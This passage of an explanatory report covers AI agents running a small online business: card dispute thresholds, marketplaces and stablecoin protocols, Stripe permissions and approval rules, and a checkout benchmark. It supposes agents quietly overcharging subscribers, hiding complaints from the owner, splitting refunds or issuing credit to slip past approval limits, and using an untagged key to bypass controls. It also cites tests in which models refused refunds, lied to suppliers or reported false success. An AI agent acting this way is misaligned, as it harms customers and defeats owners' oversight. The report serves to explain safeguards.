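| --- | --- | --- |
| Mastercard, excessive chargebacks | 100 chargebacks | 1.5% |
| Mastercard, high excessive chargebacks | 300 chargebacks | 3% |
| Visa, excessive | 1,500 disputes and fraud reports | 1.5% |

If the recipe shop's agent moves all 200 subscribers to the $25 price without telling anyone, ten of them might dispute the charge that month. Those disputes would be 5% of the shop's payments, more than three times the 1.5% limit. The shop would still not enter any of these programs, because ten chargebacks are far below either network's minimum number.

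After Stripe's card fees, the shop keeps about $970 of the extra $1,000. If the owner doesn't contest the ten disputes, each costs the $25 payment and a $15 fee, for a total of $400. The shop is still about $570 better off than if the agent had left the price alone. An agent that checked only the account balance would conclude that the price increase had worked.

Because the networks' minimums are high, the 1.5% limit matters only to fairly large sellers. At a 1.5% rate, a shop needs about 6,700 Mastercard payments a month to reach Mastercard's minimum of 100 chargebacks. It needs 100,000 Visa payments a month to reach Visa's minimum. For smaller shops, Stripe mostly decides what dispute rate is excessive. It would probably consider 5% excessive, but an owner can't know its exact limit in advance.

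A larger shop can also stay below the limits. For example, a recipe service might have 20,000 subscribers, half paying by Mastercard and half by Visa. If its agent mistakenly bills everyone twice on 1 March, it takes an extra $20 from each customer, or $400,000 in all.

If 400 of the Mastercard customers dispute the second charge in March, the rate is 4% and the shop exceeds both Mastercard limits. Mastercard can't complete the count until the month ends, so the acquirer would hear about the breach in April. With daily payouts, most of the extra money would have reached the shop's bank account in the first week of March.

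But customers read their card statements on different days, and the usual 120-day deadline for complaints gives them until late June. If the same 400 people complain evenly from March to June, Mastercard counts 100 complaints a month. That is at most 1% of the shop's Mastercard payments, so the shop never crosses Mastercard's limit. To cross Visa's limit, 1,500 customers out of 10,000 would have to complain in a single month. The agent could take $400,000 by mistake without putting the shop in either network's program.

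Stripe might notice sooner because it monitors transactions, and it can hold back a payment if it reasonably believes a dispute is likely. A shop suddenly taking twice its usual amount from the same cards on the same day is an obvious thing to look for. The unannounced increase to $25 is much harder to spot because many honest businesses raise their prices by that much. Stripe would see customers with saved cards paying a little more but could not tell that nobody had warned them.

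Many overcharged customers never file a dispute. Some don't notice an extra $5, and others email the shop to ask for their money back. Those emails are probably the earliest warning, but the owner may not read any of them if the agent answers them. The agent might refund the people who complain and keep overcharging everyone else, which would hold down the number of chargebacks.

Stripe makes the account holder responsible for reviewing the transaction history. It promises to help correct errors reported within 60 days, but a charge that the agent ordered may not count as an error, since Stripe carried out the request as sent. The account holder could then ask Stripe to refund the customers, but Stripe may refuse or delay a refund that would push the account balance below zero. An account holder who has already received the payouts may therefore have to put money back first.

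## Other routes: marketplaces and stablecoin payments

Stripe checks who owns a shop before the shop can charge a real card. On a marketplace such as Gumroad, that check may not happen until after customers have paid. For an agent that takes stablecoins, which are digital tokens that track the value of a currency, it may not happen until someone wants to move the money to a bank account.

### Gumroad as the legal seller

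Gumroad hosts sales pages for people who make e-books, software and other downloads. On 1 January 2025, it became the merchant of record for these sales, meaning it is legally the seller. It collects and pays sales tax worldwide. If the recipe shop's owner lists the $12 booklet there, the owner supplies the booklet and Gumroad resells it.

Under a clause of Gumroad's terms quoted by ConductAtlas, the supplier provides a "suggested retail price" and Gumroad reserves the right to set the actual price. An agent therefore has less control over the price on Gumroad than it has in a Stripe account.

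Gumroad also absorbs the penalties that come with chargebacks, according to its *Account suspension FAQ*, whereas Stripe would charge the recipe shop a $15 fee for each chargeback. To limit its losses, Gumroad suspends sellers with too many chargebacks, such as $100 of chargebacks on $1,000 of sales. It then holds the seller's balance for 30 to 45 days in case more arrive.

### Identity and payout details

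Gumroad reviews every account before the first payout. If an account fails, Gumroad may refund the customers, so an agent could evidently write the booklet, list it and take orders before the review.

The owner has to step in when the money is due. Entering payout details on Gumroad sets up an account with Stripe or PayPal, which does its own review. According to documentation of Gumroad's code, the software creates the Stripe account when an eligible seller adds a bank account. If Stripe or PayPal refuses the seller, Gumroad can't pay the seller and suggests refunding the customers. So an owner whom Stripe has banned may be no better off on Gumroad.

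Gumroad can ask for a Social Security or taxpayer number, government identification and bank details, according to ConductAtlas' *Identity Verification Data Collection*. Its terms dated August 2026 also let it hold a seller's earnings while an identity check is incomplete, and ConductAtlas found no maximum period for this. An agent without an owner might therefore make sales there and never receive the money.

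Gumroad suspends about 50,000 accounts a month and says most of them belong to scammers or spammers. It doesn't email the people it suspends, so an owner who has left an agent in charge might notice only that sales have stopped. The agent might try opening a second account, but Gumroad's August terms forbid additional accounts that evade a suspension or misrepresent the seller's identity.

Other marketplaces review sellers at different points. Creem, another merchant of record, reviews a store before it can accept live payments (Creem's *Account Reviews*), so an agent there has to wait for approval much as it would with Stripe. Polar reviews accounts after Stripe onboarding, at the first payout and when revenue reaches certain thresholds. Fourthwall holds the first payout until its staff have reviewed the shop, in addition to Stripe's own setup (Fourthwall's *Site Verification Before Your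 First Payout*).

### Payments too small for a card

Suppose the shop also wants to sell recipes to other people's meal-planning agents for 5 cents each. At Stripe's standard rate, the fee on a 5-cent card payment would be about 30 cents, or six times the price. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) uses similar figures to argue that agents paying a few cents at a time can't rely on card networks.

The shop could instead sell 100 recipes in advance for $5. But the buyer would then have to open an account, choose a plan and enter a card number. Stripe's *Machine payments* describes these steps as an obstacle for agents because they require a person.

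x402 is an open protocol for small payments between programs, backed by Coinbase, a large US cryptocurrency exchange. Its name comes from "402 Payment Required", a web status code that had long gone mostly unused. Buyers usually pay in USDC, a stablecoin that tracks the dollar. The tokens move on a blockchain, a public ledger kept by many computers. To send them, the buyer's software needs a wallet, which holds the secret key that signs payments.

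For a 5-cent recipe, the process in Coinbase's *How x402 Works* would go like this:

1. The buyer's software requests the recipe from the shop's server.
2. The server replies with the code 402, the price, the token it accepts and the wallet address to pay.
3. The buyer's software signs an authorization to pay 5 cents in USDC and sends the request again with the signature.
4. The server checks the payment itself or asks a facilitator, a service that verifies and submits payments for sellers.
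5. The server prepares the recipe, and either the server or the facilitator submits the payment to the blockchain.
6. Once the blockchain confirms the payment, the server sends the recipe with a record of the payment.

The exchange takes two requests and requires "no signup, API key, or contract", according to Polygon's *x402 How It Works*. A facilitator that submits the payment usually also pays the blockchain's transaction fee, known as gas. Circle, which issues USDC, calls x402 a negotiation protocol because the two programs use it to agree on payment while other systems move the money.

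The seller can't take more than the buyer has signed for, so the shop's agent needs a new signature to raise the price, unlike with a saved card. A careless buying agent might still sign for the higher price.

The buyer has less protection after paying than a card customer would. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues point out in *SoK* (2026) that x402 confirms that the money was transferred, but not that the buyer received what they paid for. The seller could send an empty page and keep the 5 cents. A card customer could dispute the charge with their bank, but Coinbase advertises stablecoin payments to sellers as having "no chargebacks".

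### What the Machine Payments Protocol adds

Stripe launched the Machine Payments Protocol (MPP) on 18 March 2026 with Tempo, a blockchain company it had incubated with the investment firm Paradigm. Weiss (2026) reported in *Stripe-backed crypto startup Tempo releases AI payments protocol, launches blockchain* that MPP supports both ordinary currency and cryptocurrency.

MPP uses the same 402 reply as x402, but the server can offer the buyer a choice between a card and stablecoins. Card payments use a Shared Payment Token, a credential that lets the seller charge the buyer within set limits. Visa (2026) released a specification and developer kit for MPP card payments on the day the protocol launched.

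Stripe's minimum is 50 cents for a card payment and 1 cent for a stablecoin payment. MPP also has sessions, which let a seller charge in fractions of a cent and collect the total later. For example, ten recipe searches at a tenth of a cent each would reach the 1-cent minimum.

Stripe's *MPP* includes a short prompt for getting a coding agent to add a 50-cent charge to an existing API. At Stripe's standard card rate, fees would take about 31 of those 50 cents, so cards are still a poor choice for very cheap goods.

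To accept stablecoins through Stripe, the owner has to turn on the payment method in the Dashboard and wait for Stripe's approval. Stablecoin payment is available to businesses in every US state except New York, and businesses in more than 30 other countries can ask for access. For payments over MPP, Stripe gives the shop a deposit address, converts the tokens received there and adds the money to the shop's ordinary balance. The shop can also accept x402 payments this way.

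Customers can also pay in stablecoins. Stripe's *Stablecoin payments* describes a checkout in which the customer chooses a wallet and a token, and the seller receives local currency.

All of these payments need a Stripe account, so the identity check and Stripe's power to hold back payouts still apply.

### A wallet that the agent controls

An x402 server can request payment to any compatible wallet address, so it doesn't have to use Stripe. An agent can create a wallet by generating a key, without giving a name or date of birth. Facilitators may set their own conditions, but Coinbase treats using a facilitator as optional. The agent still needs somewhere to run its server, and a person may be paying for that.

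| Route | Approval before the first sale | Identity check | If the goods never arrive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Card through Stripe | Stripe activates the account | Before the first sale | The buyer can ask the bank for a chargeback |
| Gumroad | Gumroad's full review can come later | By the first payout | The buyer can ask Gumroad for a refund or the bank for a chargeback |
| Stablecoins through Stripe | Stripe activates the account and approves the payment method | Before the first sale | The buyer can ask the account holder for a refund |
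| Stablecoins to the agent's own wallet | Nobody has to approve the seller | Usually when someone exchanges the tokens for bank money | The buyer can ask the agent for a refund |

The agent's wallet is of little use for selling the $12 booklet to the public. Coinbase says more than 150 million people hold stablecoins, which is less than 2% of the world's population, and those people don't necessarily shop with them. The more likely buyers are other people's software.

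The agent can spend its tokens on services that accept them, such as data or computing. Turning them into dollars in a bank account generally requires an exchange. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, expects businesses that handle such tokens to have controls, and exchanges generally identify their customers. Zhang and colleagues also describe tools that trace where tokens have been and score the risk. An owner with a valid passport might still have trouble cashing out the agent's earnings if the tokens had passed through suspicious wallets.

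### Real and artificial x402 payments

The number of x402 payments is a poor guide to how many customers an agent might find. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) counted 136.7 million payments on Base, the busier of the two blockchains it studied, from 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026. These payments were worth $44.1 million, an average of 32 cents each. On Solana, the other blockchain, it counted 49.5 million payments worth $9.0 million, but with a looser rule that may have included other transfers.

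The blockchain doesn't show who controls a wallet, so one operator can create thousands of apparent customers. To look for this on Base, the researchers traced where each wallet's money came from and where the recipient sent it. They grouped wallets that had the same distinctive source of funds or suspiciously similar addresses, then checked whether money ever left the group.

| Type of payment on Base | Share of payments | Value |
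| --- | --- | --- |
| Artificial, because a wallet paid itself or the money stayed in a closed group | 21.2% | $23.9 million |
| Between linked wallets in a group that was not fully closed | 63.8% | $7.4 million |
| To a recipient outside any group that the researchers could link to the buyer | 15.0% | $12.8 million |

In November 2025, three wallets paid themselves about 27 million times and then stopped within two seconds of one another. In another case, one funder sent $40 or $50 to each of 337 wallets. Those wallets made 31.6 million payments to one address belonging to a service called lnpay, and 98% of that money went back to the funder. The operator's net cost was $6,917.

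Ling and colleagues suggest that this sort of traffic was a way to climb public rankings, which favor services with many payments, while facilitators were paying the gas fees. The daily count dropped sharply when the largest facilitator began charging for each payment on 1 January 2026, although some of the large groups were winding down that month anyway. Payments averaged about 145,500 a day in the first half of 2026.

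The researchers make no claim about any operator's intent. They count only the first type as certainly artificial, because payments between linked wallets could be real purchases made through a company that manages wallets for many users.

The clearest evidence of real commerce is a much smaller amount, the $187,861 that buyers with no detected link to the seller paid to services listed in Coinbase's public directory. That is about $20,000 a month for the entire directory, or as much as five recipe shops with 200 subscribers each would take in. Private services outside the directory could add to it, and the study's upper limit for genuine trade is $20.3 million.

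An agent selling through the directory would probably earn very little. The directory had 25,163 listings that accepted payment on Base, but they shared only 811 recipient addresses. Of these, 624 had ever received a payment, and the median total received by those 624 was $3.96. When the researchers contacted the 910 websites behind the listings, only 474 returned a working request for payment.

Other estimates are much larger. *Hardening x402* (2026) cites one of $600 million a year as of early 2026, while the Base count works out to about $58 million a year. The counting rule could explain a gap that large. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) explains that an x402 payment looks the same on the blockchain as any other signed USDC transfer of its type. Ling and colleagues counted only transfers submitted by known x402 facilitators. If they had counted every transfer of that type, their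 total would have been $772 million.

### The argument over agent-held wallets

*The Web4 Agent Economy* argues that agents must be able to earn money and pay for their own resources to be truly independent. Zhang and colleagues give more practical reasons for using a blockchain. An agent may need to use hundreds of unfamiliar services during one task, and a card network would have to authorize each purchase separately. With a blockchain, the agent can build payment into the task, both sides can verify the payment without already trusting each other, and sellers avoid chargebacks.

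Zhang and colleagues also warn that giving agents control of money creates serious risks. A valid signature proves someone used the right key, but it doesn't identify the person responsible or show that the agent was acting as intended. Someone could steal the key or trick the agent with instructions hidden in a web page, and the resulting payments would still pass the technical checks. Even without an attacker, an agent could make a series of small payments that each follow the rules but together exceed what its owner meant to allow.

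*Hardening x402* describes a privacy problem. Each payment includes a web address, a description and a reason in plain text, which the seller's payment server and the facilitator can read. A meal-planning agent that buys recipes for someone with diabetes could reveal the illness to both.

Sellers who take cards can also cheat customers or leak their data, but a processor can freeze the seller's money and a bank can reverse the payment. If an agent alone controls a stablecoin wallet, the buyer may have no one else to turn to. Nor may the owner, if the agent loses the key or sends the tokens to a thief.

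Most of the practical benefits don't depend on the agent having sole control of a wallet. The recipe shop can accept 5-cent payments through Stripe, with a known account holder and a way to issue refunds. An owner Stripe doesn't serve could hold the wallet personally and have the agent's server direct payments to it. The agent could then sell recipes without being able to spend the proceeds.

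## Provider controls: permissions, approval rules and spending limits

The recipe shop's owner can limit what an agent does in the shop's Stripe account. Permissions on the agent's key determine which records the agent can read or change, and approval rules require a person to approve some of its requests. Stripe enforces both on its own servers, so they still work when the model makes a bad decision.

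As of November 2026, however, the default approval rules cover refunds but not charges. An agent with broad permissions could charge a customer's saved card $2,000 without approval, even though it would need approval for a $50 refund.

### Permissions on a restricted key

A new restricted key has no permissions unless the owner adds them. The owner chooses None, Read or Write for each Stripe resource, such as customers, prices and refunds. If an agent makes a request its key doesn't allow, Stripe returns an error.

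For the recipe shop, the owner might choose:

- Write for products, prices, payment links and refunds
- Read for customers, subscriptions, invoices and PaymentIntents
- None for everything else

With this key, the agent could put a new booklet on sale and answer questions about bills. It couldn't charge a saved card, because that requires creating or changing a PaymentIntent, an invoice or a subscription. New customers could still subscribe through a payment link, since Stripe creates the subscription when they pay.

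These settings would also prevent the unannounced price increase. The agent could create a $25 price but couldn't move the 200 existing subscribers to it. But the agent also couldn't cancel a subscription for a customer who asked. Write permission covers creating, changing and deleting a record, so the owner can't allow cancellations alone.

The owner cannot limit a permission by amount, so an agent that can refund $5 can also refund $500 to anyone who paid that much.

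Stripe recommends a separate key for each use, which lets the owner view one agent's requests in a separate log. The owner can also attach an access policy so that a key works only from certain internet addresses or countries. This makes a stolen key less useful, but an agent running on the shop's server would pass the check.

### How an approval rule works

An administrator creates an approval rule by choosing an action, such as creating a refund, and then deciding whether Stripe should hold matching requests for approval or block them. Stripe's *Set up two-party approvals* describes three kinds of condition that can narrow the rule:

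- The amount, for example only refunds above $100
- The actor, meaning a team member or an agent-tagged key
- The rate, meaning how many requests arrive within a certain time

The owner tags a key for an agent by selecting "Authorizing agent access to your account" when Stripe asks what the key is for. The key has only the permissions the owner chose, but the tag lets Stripe distinguish the agent's requests from others. Stripe also adds a set of default approval rules when the owner creates the first key tagged this way.

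Suppose a rule requires approval for refunds above $100, and the agent tries to refund $250:

1. Stripe returns an error named `approval_required` and creates an approval request.
2. The agent can add a reason, such as "The customer paid for the same course twice".
3. A reviewer reads the request in the Dashboard or Stripe's phone app and approves or denies it.
4. If the reviewer approves, Stripe makes the refund and the agent doesn't have to try again. If the reviewer denies it, nothing changes.

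A request expires if nobody approves it within 14 days. When an agent is connected through the owner's sign-in, the owner has only 24 hours to confirm a refund.

The administrator can choose reviewers by name or by role, but Stripe emails only those chosen by name. If a shop assigns reviews to the "Administrators" role and nobody checks the Dashboard, the customer could wait two weeks for an answer. Some customers would dispute the charge with their bank before then, and the shop would also owe a $15 dispute fee.

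Stripe doesn't let people approve their own requests, but it treats an agent-tagged key as a separate actor from the person who runs the account. A sole owner can therefore approve the agent's requests.

### The gap in the default rules

Stripe's default rules for agent-tagged keys require approval for six actions: creating a refund, canceling a subscription, creating a payout, converting currency, and starting an outbound payment or transfer. The defaults don't cover creating a PaymentIntent or a subscription, although both can charge a customer. The owner can add rules for those two, but Stripe offers no approval rule for several other ways of collecting money from customers.

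| Agent's action | Default rule for an agent-tagged key | Owner can set a rule | Confirmation when the agent uses the owner's sign-in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refund a customer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cancel a subscription | Yes | Yes | No |
| Create a PaymentIntent | No | Yes | Not available through the MCP server |
| Create a subscription | No | Yes | No |
| Change a subscription's price | No | No | No |
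| Finalize an invoice | No | No | No |
| Create a payment link | No | No | No |

The defaults mostly protect the account holder's money, whereas a mistaken charge hurts the customer first.

Adding both missing rules may not stop the price increase. The agent could move existing subscribers to the $25 price, and Stripe would create the PaymentIntents itself when the subscriptions renewed. Stripe doesn't explain whether an approval rule for PaymentIntents applies in that case. A rule that covers only requests from agent-tagged keys probably wouldn't apply, because the agent didn't send the request. Withholding Write permission for subscriptions and invoices would be safer.

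Payment links are less worrying because Stripe creates the PaymentIntent only during checkout, according to Stripe's *The Payment Link object*. If the agent lists the $12 booklet at $120, most customers will see the price and leave. A false description is more dangerous because customers might pay $12 for a booklet that doesn't exist, and the amount would look normal.

The agent could also give money away without making a refund. Stripe lets an owner set approval rules for credit notes, which reduce what a customer owes on an invoice, and for changes to a customer's credit balance, but neither rule is among the defaults. An agent that needs approval for a $250 refund might therefore offer $250 of credit instead, if its key allows this.

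Stripe's page on API keys includes "account configuration changes" among the defaults, but Stripe's list of default rules doesn't include them. The owner can add rules for changing a bank account and for inviting an administrator. Both are worth adding, because an agent that changed the bank account could misdirect every later payout.

Stripe has stricter defaults for agents that pay suppliers or move the shop's savings. Stripe's *Treasury for agents* describes tools for sending money, transferring it between balances and converting currencies. A person must approve any action that moves real money unless the account holder changes that setting. The agent can add a new recipient without this approval, so whoever approves a payment should check who is being paid as well as how much.

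### Four requests under different rules

Suppose the shop has started selling cooking courses, and customers now sometimes pay hundreds of dollars. The agent has a tagged key with Write permission for PaymentIntents and refunds. It sends its requests directly to Stripe's API because the MCP server has no function for creating PaymentIntents.

Suppose an agent has to charge a customer $20, or 2,000 cents. If it converts dollars to cents twice, it will request 200,000 cents, which is $2,000.

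| Agent's request | Default rules | Approval for charges and refunds above $100 | Block on charges above $100, approval for every refund |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $20 charge | Goes to the bank | Goes to the bank | Goes to the bank |
| $2,000 charge | Goes to the bank | Waits for approval | Stripe rejects it |
| $50 refund | Waits for approval | Goes through | Waits for approval |
| $250 refund | Waits for approval | Waits for approval | Waits for approval |

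Under the defaults, only the customer's bank could stop the $2,000 charge. If the bank approved it and the customer later disputed it, the shop would lose a $58.30 card fee and the $15 dispute fee, a total of $73.30. That is more than the $50 refund the agent needs permission to issue.

The middle column follows an example in *Advancing developer craft*, by Bu and Rajpurkar, where a support agent could refund up to $100 without approval. They changed only the refund rule, so an owner who copied their settings would still have no limit on charges.

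Stripe allows only one active rule for each action. The owner can hold charges above $100 for approval or block them, but can't hold those above $100 and also block those above $1,000. For a shop whose most expensive course costs $400, blocking everything above $500 might be sensible, because it would stop a mistaken $2,000 charge without anyone having to review it and wouldn't block real sales.

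A limit on the size of each charge doesn't help when the agent makes many small mistakes. If it charges 200 subscribers an extra $20 each, it takes $4,000 without any single charge reaching a $100 limit. The owner could also require approval once the agent makes more than ten charges in an hour. Ten customers would still pay the extra $20, but the other 190 charges would wait for approval.

Stripe lists no condition for the total amount charged. An agent limited to $100 a charge and ten charges an hour could still take $1,000 an hour, or $24,000 a day. Zhang and colleagues warned of the same problem with stablecoins.

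### Untagged keys and sole owners

The default rules apply only to agent-tagged keys. If the owner gives the agent an ordinary restricted key, even a refund can go through without approval.

Starting in December 2026, Stripe's MCP server will reject untagged keys, but an agent that can write code can bypass the server and send requests directly to the API with whatever key it has.

The agent would have trouble making itself an untagged key, because people create these keys in the Dashboard, according to Lane's website, API Evangelist (2026). But it might find an existing one. For example, a coding agent that maintains the shop's website may be able to read the website's key on the server. Stripe would then be unable to tell the agent's requests from the website's.

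A company with several employees can write approval rules, which Bu and Rajpurkar say apply to both people and agents, and to requests through the API, the MCP server or the Dashboard. The company would need to choose the conditions carefully, because a rule for all PaymentIntents could also hold up ordinary sales on its website.

If an account has only one member, Stripe saves a two-party approval rule only if the rule is limited to agent-tagged keys. The sole owner can't require approval for requests made with an untagged key, and probably can't require it for an agent that uses the owner's sign-in, since that agent acts as the owner. A tagged key is therefore the better choice for a one-person business, even though signing in takes less work.

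### Limits on the buyer's side

The customer's bank offers some protection, but mostly at the first payment. European rules known as Strong Customer Authentication require many online customers to prove their identity in two ways, such as a password and a code sent to their phone, and a selling agent can't do this for them.

The seller's software can mark a later charge to a saved card as "off-session", which Stripe defines as a payment where the customer isn't in the checkout and can't respond to a request from the bank. If the customer saved the card properly, Stripe treats the charge as started by the merchant, and it can be exempt from authentication. Stripe says the seller must have an agreement with the customer, who must have authenticated either when saving the card or at the first payment.

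The exemption makes ordinary subscriptions possible, since few people want to enter a code every month, but a subscriber might not hear from the bank when the agent charges $25 instead of $20. Stripe automatically requests the exemption for these later charges, according to its *Saving payment methods for subscriptions after Strong Customer Authentication (SCA) regulations*. The bank can refuse the exemption, but it doesn't know what price the customer agreed to.

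A Shared Payment Token gives the buyer a firmer limit. It works for only one seller, up to a set amount and for a set time, and doesn't reveal the full card number. Kaliski (2026), who works on agent payments at Stripe, demonstrated one at a conference for AI engineers in *Building safe Payment Infrastructure for the autonomous economy*. The token let one test seller charge up to $25 within 30 days, though the card behind it had a higher limit. Stripe rejected the seller's request for $50, then accepted a smaller charge.

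The buyer's limit applies even if the shop's owner has set no approval rules. If a customer's meal-planning agent issues the recipe shop a token with a $20 limit, the shop's agent can't use it to charge $25. The meal-planning agent can also revoke the token at any time.

A buying agent may choose the spending limit, which weakens the limit as a control. According to Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent*, the agent sets the maximum to match the transaction total. If it misreads the price of a $25 course as $250, it may create a token with a $250 limit. The buyer then needs a separate control on the agent, such as the spending approvals in the wallet listed in Stripe's *Everything we announced at Sessions 2026* (2026).

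After Kaliski's talk, someone asked whether an agent could have $25 a week to spend. Kaliski suggested recurring authorizations or additional tokens, each for a single seller. He didn't describe a weekly budget that would cover several sellers and reset automatically.

The seller charges the token by creating a PaymentIntent. If the shop's owner requires approval for every PaymentIntent the agent creates, the buyer's software has to wait, and a token that lasts an hour may expire before the owner looks at the request. Requiring approval only above a set amount would avoid this for small sales.

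Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, uses signed digital records called mandates. A buyer can sign a mandate for a particular cart and price, or one that sets conditions under which an agent can buy later. A mandate is mainly evidence of what the buyer authorized, which would be useful if the buyer later said that an agent had ordered the wrong course. A Shared Payment Token, by contrast, lets the seller collect money within a limit that Stripe enforces.

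### Confirmation in the assistant and the developer's code

An assistant set to ask before each tool call also asks about actions that Stripe doesn't hold for approval, including changing a subscription and creating a payment link. This setting suits an owner who is at the computer, but an agent running the shop overnight would stop at its first approval request.

The MCP server's general writing tool covers many actions, so the owner also has to read more than the tool's name when approving a request. If the owner approves a payment link and tells the assistant to stop asking about that tool, later cancellations may also go through without approval.

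Developers can add a human approval step to their own code. Stripe's *Guardrails for money movement* gives an example built with Portia AI, a framework for controlling agents. A customer emails to say that a hoverboard didn't work. The agent compares the email with the shop's refund policy and decides whether to give a refund. Before the agent can call the refund tool, the program shows the agent's reasoning to a person, who types "y" to continue. Any other answer ends the process without a refund.

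The program in that example recognizes a refund by the tool's name, `create_refund`. Stripe has since moved refunds into the general writing tool, so the pause might never happen if a developer copied the example unchanged. A newer version would have to inspect the contents of each request. Stripe's own refund rule would still apply to requests made with a tagged key.

The most cautious arrangement lets the agent read the account but not change it. Anthropic's *Connect Stripe* tells administrators of Claude Tag, a service that answers questions in a company's workplace channels, to use a restricted key with read-only permissions and to consider starting in test mode. Claude never receives the key, because a separate program, the Agent Proxy, adds it to each request on the way to Stripe.

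Claude doesn't have the key, so a malicious message can't trick Claude into revealing it. Because Claude's access is read-only, such a message also can't get it to make a refund, but could still lead it to disclose a customer's billing details. Claude can't sell anything through this connection either, so a shop that wants an agent to take payments has to accept more risk.

### A limit in the prompt and a limit at Stripe

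Telling the agent "Never refund more than $100 without asking me" might work most of the time. It can fail because the instruction is only part of the text that the model uses to choose its next action. That text also includes the customer's email, which may be angry or persuasive, or contain hidden instructions. An agent that can read email and make refunds can receive an instruction through one tool and carry it out with the other, so Stripe warns users to be careful when combining its server with others.

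Agents are "nondeterministic and very eager to please", according to Bu and Rajpurkar, so even one that tries to follow instructions may not do exactly what the owner wants. The same agent could refuse a $250 refund on Monday and grant it on Tuesday because the customer worded the request differently.

An approval rule doesn't depend on the model's judgment. When the agent asks for $250, Stripe compares that number with the owner's $100 limit. The customer's email can't affect the comparison, because Stripe never reads it. The agent can't make an exception either, unless it has a way to change the rule. Kaliski likewise says that a payment token's limit works because Stripe enforces it outside the agent.

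Stripe can check that a refund doesn't exceed the $100 limit, but not whether the customer deserves it. An agent trying to help might split a $250 refund into refunds of $100, $100 and $50, which are all within the limit. The owner could add a rate condition to catch this, or tell the agent in its prompt not to split refunds. Prompts are still necessary for decisions that Stripe can't check, such as what to promise customers and when to apologize.

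### Approving requests by habit

The usual objection to approval rules is that people stop reading the requests. If the recipe shop's agent asks for 40 refunds a month and the first 39 are reasonable, the owner may approve the fortieth without reading it. The reason attached to the request doesn't necessarily help, because the agent writes it. If the agent misunderstood the customer's email, its explanation will contain the same mistake.

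An approval threshold can let the owner focus on large requests. In Rajpurkar's example, the owner had to review the $250 refund but not the $50 one. If only two of 40 requests exceed a $100 threshold, the owner has time to open the customer's email and check the original payment.

But the threshold has to fit the shop's prices. A shop that sells only $12 booklets and $20 subscriptions would never make a single refund above $100, so Rajpurkar's rule would never require approval. That owner would do better to require approval when the agent makes more than, say, five refunds in a day. Occasional refunds would still go through without approval, but a sudden run of them would be held up. Such a run might mean that the agent had misread the policy or that someone had found a way to persuade it to give refunds.

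Blocking an action prevents owners from approving it out of habit, because there is nothing to approve. Agents that write recipes and answer questions don't need to change the shop's bank account or invite an administrator, so the owner can block both actions. Stripe records approvals and denials in the account's security history. An owner who finds 200 approvals and no denials there should consider whether the agent is that reliable or nobody has been reading its requests.

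### Shutting off an agent

If the agent goes wrong, the owner can expire its key in the Dashboard, and Stripe will refuse any further requests made with it. If the agent uses the owner's sign-in, the owner can revoke that session instead. The owner can also rotate the key, but if they choose a grace period, Stripe will accept both the old and new keys for up to seven days. This is convenient for replacing a key on a website, but it could let an agent that is overcharging people continue to do so.

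Expiring the key doesn't undo what the agent has already set up. Customers can still pay through the agent's payment links until someone deactivates them, and subscriptions will renew at whatever price the agent chose. The owner of the recipe shop would have to find the 200 subscriptions at $25 and change them back before the next billing date.

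## Controlled tests: can agents build checkouts, pass identity checks and treat customers fairly

The recipe shop's owner would want to know how often agents make mistakes and whether they treat customers honestly before deciding how closely to supervise one. Researchers have tested both in simulations. The best models did most of the work of building a checkout. But when researchers told agents to make as much money as they could in a simulated business, several recent models refused refunds or lied to suppliers.

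### Stripe's checkout benchmark

Rajpurkar's keynote demonstration showed one agent building one checkout. In *Can AI agents build real Stripe integrations?*, Liang and Ho describe a larger test that they and other Stripe employees designed. It has 11 environments, each with a task for the agent and the code, database and scripts of a typical software project. In one, the agent has to replace an old card form with Stripe Checkout.

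Each environment comes with test keys, so the agent can make payments without moving real money. Every model used the same tools, including a terminal, a browser and a way to search for information about Stripe.

Stripe scored the work with automatic graders, which are programs that send requests to the finished software, click through its pages, or both. Some also check the Stripe test account for the objects a correct solution would have created. For example, if an agent reports that it completed a test purchase, a grader can look for a successful Checkout Session instead of relying on the agent's report.

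Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 92% on four "full-stack" tasks, which involve both the shop's server and the pages that customers see. GPT-5.2 averaged 73% on two problem sets, each about a single Stripe feature. These results surprised Stripe's staff, who had chosen hard tasks that they hoped the models would fail. After rough trials in mid-2025, they had expected agents to manage the server work but struggle with the rest.

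In the card-form task, the agent also had to prove the new checkout worked by buying something through it. Nobody had told the agent how to pay, and in one run it used Link, Stripe's digital wallet.

In one problem set, agents had to work out the settings behind 20 finished payment pages. They had to find the products in the catalog and notice details such as shipping charges and tax collection. Agents got more than 80% of the settings right. On one page, the best agent opened a menu to check for hidden options and added those it found to its answer.

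### What a 92% score means for a shop

Opus 4.5 could have averaged 92% by scoring 92% on all four tasks, or 100% on three and 68% on the fourth. The average doesn't measure how many customers would pay the right amount, because that depends on what the agent got wrong. If it left out a box for a phone number, every charge could still be correct, but if it set the recipe subscription at 20 cents, every charge would be wrong.

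Small errors also add up. If a payment page has five settings and an agent has an 80% chance of getting each one right, independently of the others, it would get all five right on only about a third of its pages. Liang and Ho write that "a mostly correct integration is a failure" when the software handles payments.

Some of the failures would be hard for an owner to notice. In one group of tasks, agents had to update an old version of Stripe's code package without changing what the software did. Some tested their work by looking up a customer who didn't exist. Stripe returned an error, which the agents took as proof that the software was working.

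They were partly right, because the error showed that the request had reached Stripe. But the software might still have failed for a real customer. An agent could tell the recipe shop's owner that an update was finished even though none of the 200 subscribers could open their billing pages. In a more successful run, the agent wrote scripts to create test data, then used the data to check its work.

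Other agents got stuck in the browser. One combined several steps into a single command and accidentally moved the cursor out of the payment form, so nothing it typed afterward was entered. Refreshing the page would have fixed this, but the agent decided it couldn't recover and gave up. This failure is less dangerous for a shop than the false success, because the owner knows the checkout isn't ready.

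Stripe has an interest in these results because it sells the payment system the agents worked on and wants developers to use agents with it. It also thanks Anthropic, which makes Opus 4.5, for help with evaluating agents. But Stripe described the failures openly and released the first set of tasks, so others can run them. It also corrected mistakes in its documentation that the early runs uncovered.

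Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, so the two scores probably understate what agents can now build. Even a higher score wouldn't show whether an agent treats customers fairly, because the benchmark wasn't designed to test that. An agent can build a faultless checkout and still set an unfair price or ignore a customer who wants a refund.

### Identity checks in RepliBench

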